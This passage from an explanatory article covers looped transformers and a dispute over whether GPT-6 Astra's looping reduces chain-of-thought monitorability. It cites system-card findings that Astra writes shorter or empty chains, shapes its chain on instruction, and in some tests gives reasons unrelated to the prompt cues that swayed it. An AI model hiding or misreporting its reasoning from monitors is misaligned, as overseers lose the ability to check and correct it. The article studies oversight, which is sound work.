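Other conversions loop only the middle layers, as Huginn does. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, divided the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct into six input layers, twelve looped ones and six output layers. Before each new loop, a small module combines the returning state h with the output p of the input layers:

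u = h + g · (W_p p + W_s h − h)

The matrices W_p and W_s translate the two vectors, and the number g controls how much of the translation enters the state. When g = 0, the state returns unchanged. The first loop skips this step, so before training, a single loop gives exactly the same output as the original model.

Shapiro considers input injection essential because repeated passes without it push the states outside the range that the layers learned to process in their original training. To test its effect, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen looped the middle four layers of OLMo-2-1B and trained the model on another 50 billion tokens, once with injection and once without. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

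| Version | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, with injection | 40.9% | 56.2% |
| Looped, without injection | 43.9% | 50.8% |
| Not looped, same training data | 44.1% | – |

Injection more than doubled the gain from extra passes, but the model still improved without it. A short loop in the middle layers therefore doesn't need injection, and Ouro also works without it. Injection could matter more in a loop of 32 passes, because there are many more chances to lose information about the text.

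Shapiro's training task gives the clearest evidence that a returning state can carry an intermediate result. The model reads rules such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve. Eve passes to Kai" and must work out who comes three passes after Ben. Training first rewarded the model for having "Max" readable in its state after the first loop, "Eve" after the second and "Kai" after the third. The final 1,000 training steps rewarded only the last answer. Afterwards, 625 of 640 states still contained the right name for their loop.

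A loop cannot attend to the states of earlier loops, so one step's result can reach the next only through the returning state. Injection supplies the rules again in each loop, but not the current name.

After training on problems with up to eight steps, the looped model solved 84.0% of test problems with 1 to 14 steps. The same base model solved 72.1% when trained to write out its steps. On problems with 11 to 14 steps, the looped model solved 53.1% and the model that wrote out its steps solved 2.5%. A version of the looped model with the original weights frozen and only six million trained parameters solved 83.8% overall. For this artificial task, a fairly small correction was enough to let middle layers use their own output as input.

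### How much do more loops help?

Returning states can grow from loop to loop if nothing limits them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified Looped Transformer*, trained a small model that runs its three layers eight times and passes each output directly to the next loop. By the eighth loop, the output was about five times as large as after the first. They compared this with a model that moves only part of the way from its current state x toward the new output h:

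x(k+1) = (1 − ηₖ) · x(k) + ηₖ · h(k+1), with ηₖ = 1/(K − k)

K is the total number of loops, and k counts from zero. With four loops, the weights ηₖ are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If the state starts at 0 and the proposed state is 12 in every loop, the state moves to 3, 6, 9 and finally 12. The method resembles the smaller steps that help when researchers loop an unmodified model, but this model is trained with them from the beginning.

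With eight loops, the two models had similar perplexities, 11.1 with direct feedback and 10.8 with gradual steps. Running both for 32 loops without further training raised perplexity to 57.7 with direct feedback but only to 17.7 with gradual steps. Even the model with gradual steps therefore did worse with 32 loops than with the eight it was trained for. Gradual steps limit the increase partly because each step gets smaller as the total number of loops grows.

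Training for more loops avoids this problem but may add little. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen trained three versions of their converted model, each with a different average number of passes.

| Average passes in training | GSM8K after one pass | GSM8K after the average number | Average of 17 non-math tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.9% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| 8 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| 32 | 4.1% | 57.0% | 56.6% |

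Going from 4 to 32 passes raised the math score by less than one point. The model trained for 32 passes can do almost nothing after only one pass, so it seems to spread a similar amount of useful work over many more passes.

In the four-pass version, the most likely next token stayed the same through all four passes in 95.6% of cases. When it changed, the final choice had almost always been among the top five after the first pass. The extra passes therefore mostly refined a choice among candidates the model had already found, though changing a few tokens can be enough to alter the solution to a math problem.

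Small models trained as loops from the start also show diminishing returns. Huang and colleagues trained 12-layer models that run their whole stack one to four times. The error on web text fell from 0.896 bits per byte with one loop to 0.885 with two, 0.879 with three and 0.873 with four, but four loops took 3.9 times as long per token as one. A model that instead passed each token's final state to the next position reached 0.877 and took 1.1 times as long as the single loop.

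Extra loops can also make answers worse. When Shapiro forced the converted model to keep looping after it had reached the answer, it moved on to the next name in 93% of cases. On general science questions, an earlier version of the model got 155 right after one loop, the same as the original model, but only 71 after eight. A looped model therefore needs a way to stop at the right time. Ouro has a trained gate that does this, but Shapiro's attempt to train a similar mechanism failed.

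A looped model's ordinary performance can greatly underestimate how much sequential work its existing layers could do after a little more training. Without any adjustment, Ouro-1.4B reliably followed only about two lines of Jin and colleagues' programs, however many loops it ran, and Huginn did no better with 32 loops than with eight. With an adjustment trained on longer programs, Ouro followed 60 lines after four loops and at least 160 after eight, twice its original number. Both models eventually got worse when they ran for far more loops than they had trained with.

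## What is known about looping in GPT-6 Astra and the monitoring of its reasoning

According to news reports, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, runs some of its layers more than once, as Huginn and Ouro do. Anyone can download those two models and count the loops, but outsiders can't check Astra this way because OpenAI keeps its weights and most details of its design private. If the reports are right, the question of whether people can read hidden states applies to a widely deployed model as well as to research models.

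### The reports and OpenAI's reply

On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's better performance also means the model reveals less of its "thinking". Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the information came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, and that the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that humans can't reliably understand.

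AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. A year earlier, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had called written reasoning a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety and had asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

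Pachocki soon replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the same statement.

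Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This is the closest thing to a confirmation that Astra loops. Raschka considers it highly likely that it does, but notes that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers.

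The number of loops is unknown and can't be worked out from Pachocki's statement. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra could then run from 50 to 200 layers per token, and 200 could mean 200 layers run once, 100 run twice or 50 run four times. Pachocki also didn't say whether OpenAI has trained Astra to work with more loops than it currently uses.

### Measuring how much a model can do between words

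A looped model can write out a chain of thought, and OpenAI monitors Astra's. Kahn describes looped transformers as models whose only readable output is the final answer, but that isn't true in general. The computation that looping adds before each written token happens in vectors, so it leaves no text to inspect.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step such as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it by breaking the model's operations into elementary steps that combine at most two numbers. For example, a unit with four inputs multiplies each input by a weight (one step, since all four multiplications can happen at once), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies a nonlinear function (one step), for a total depth of four. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, so making a layer much wider adds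 little depth compared with running more layers in sequence.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a version with a fixed rule for what counts as interpretable. Text counts if the model learned to write it by imitating human text, and vectors passed from one step to the next don't. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 4,096 and T = 131,072, each layer contributes 4 · 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The table applies this to four hypothetical models.

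| Model | Layers run without an interpretable step | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 2,624 |
| 32 layers, looped twice | 32 × 2 = 64 | 5,248 |
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, 100 continuous thoughts in a row | 32 × 100 = 3,200 | 262,400 |

By this measure, looping 32 layers twice is no more opaque than running 64 layers once. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's opaque serial depth is therefore at most about twice GPT-4's, whether or not it loops. Unlike recurrent depth, which repeats layers for a single token, continuous thoughts each pass a vector to the next position. Their hidden computation can therefore grow with the length of the reasoning.

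Doubling the depth is still a substantial change by historical standards. Redwood Research estimates that it would normally take years of scaling, and found no open-weight model with ordinary written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000.

The measure gives a limit on sequential work, but it doesn't indicate how well a model uses its depth. Two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they can work out before writing anything.

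### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines the monitorability of an AI system in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, confirms a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought.

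In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the monitor might judge whether a hint in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed.

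In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It remained in two others, where something in the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of it. A monitor given only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to quirks of the tests.

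AISI's tests suggest that Astra's time horizon without a written chain of thought may have increased about tenfold. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

Astra is also better at following instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The instructions are harmless, but a monitor has less reason to trust written reasoning that the model can shape at will. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor performance on such tests as good news. It had found that this kind of control decreased with more training after pretraining, but in Astra it increased during reinforcement learning.

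OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain this greater control over the chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover the shorter chains, which account for most of the lost monitorability, or the greater ability to work without any chain. Control and the ability to work without a chain may not be fully separate, though, since OpenAI found that they rose together.

### Whether looping caused the decline

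Raschka argues that nobody has shown that looping is the cause. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less text to solve the same problem. He compares two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the smaller Luna. Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, but he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

He is right about the evidence, because Astra and Sol differ in many ways and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that changes only the looping. The comparison with Luna is less reassuring about monitoring, because a short chain of thought gives a monitor less to examine, whatever made it short, and short chains accounted for most of the gap in OpenAI's tests. Redwood Research also considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

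Raschka describes a different kind of feedback in the full-bandwidth transformer, a model with one billion parameters that combines the last hidden state at one position with the token embedding at the next. It wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They didn't test whether adding layers instead would have had the same effect.

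In November, OpenAI's broader study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models reason better without writing when their pretrained version has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architectural changes had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and urges all leading developers to publish their figures.

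These findings support Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder even without a new architecture, but they don't rule out that looping contributes too. Looping adds depth, and it can also improve the pretrained model itself. In a September 2026 study that Raschka summarizes, models that ran the middle half of their layers twice needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error as ordinary ones. If a developer uses the saved compute to reach a lower perplexity, part of what looks like a pretraining gain is due to looping. To separate the effect of added depth from that of a better pretrained model, researchers could compare a looped and an ordinary model with equal perplexity, and then vary the depth.

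### The fear of more loops

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting and extending the technique, which could lead to models whose reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Greenblatt shared this concern and added that OpenAI may have trained Astra for many loops and be limiting the number only for now.

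The worry has a technical basis, because a developer can increase the number of passes in a looped model without adding any weights, and sometimes with little further training. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to add layers and train them. With a small trained adjustment, Ouro kept making progress on a tracking task when it ran for eight loops instead of its usual four.

However, more loops often bring little benefit. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, found that a third pass could improve the model further but wasn't worth the extra computation. According to Raschka, more passes also slowed training and made it less stable. Several of the looped models described earlier got worse when run for many more loops than they were trained with. It is unknown whether dozens of loops would be practical in a model as large as Astra.

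Redwood Research proposes that companies publish the opaque serial depth of their models. A developer can calculate a good upper bound on this depth from the design before training starts, whereas monitorability tests need a finished model and their results depend on the tasks chosen. If OpenAI had published this figure for Astra, much of the September dispute would have been unnecessary. Pachocki said the company would share more about the architecture later.

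### Reading the loops instead of the text

Some researchers expect a looped model's states to be easier to read than those of an equally deep ordinary model. The same layers have to process the state on every pass, so the state is less likely to take a different format at each depth. The experiments with Huginn and Ouro described earlier partly support this.

A monitor could decode the state after each loop to find where the extra depth matters. In the converted OLMo model with four passes, the most likely next token rarely changed after the first pass, so a monitor could focus on the few places where it did. Decoding would not explain why the hidden computation changed the token.

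Readable states would also reduce a model's opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest counting a state as interpretable if people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from it alone. If the states between Ouro's four loops passed this test, its longest opaque computation would fall from 192 layers to 48. But decoding each state into a single predicted token probably wouldn't be enough to pass, because the states also carry intermediate results that the next token doesn't show.

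Another advantage of written reasoning over any readout is that the model takes its own written tokens as input, so the text is part of the computation, even if it's not a complete record. The words from a lens and the fuller descriptions from natural language autoencoders are translations made for the monitor, and the model's next step doesn't depend on whether they are correct.

OpenAI says it is investigating monitoring based on hidden states, among other alternatives to reading the chain of thought. Such alternatives are needed for other models too. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models it tests before release. In the technical report behind that assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are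 weakening faster than they had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and in AISI's judgment no other method can yet fully replace reading the chain of thought.
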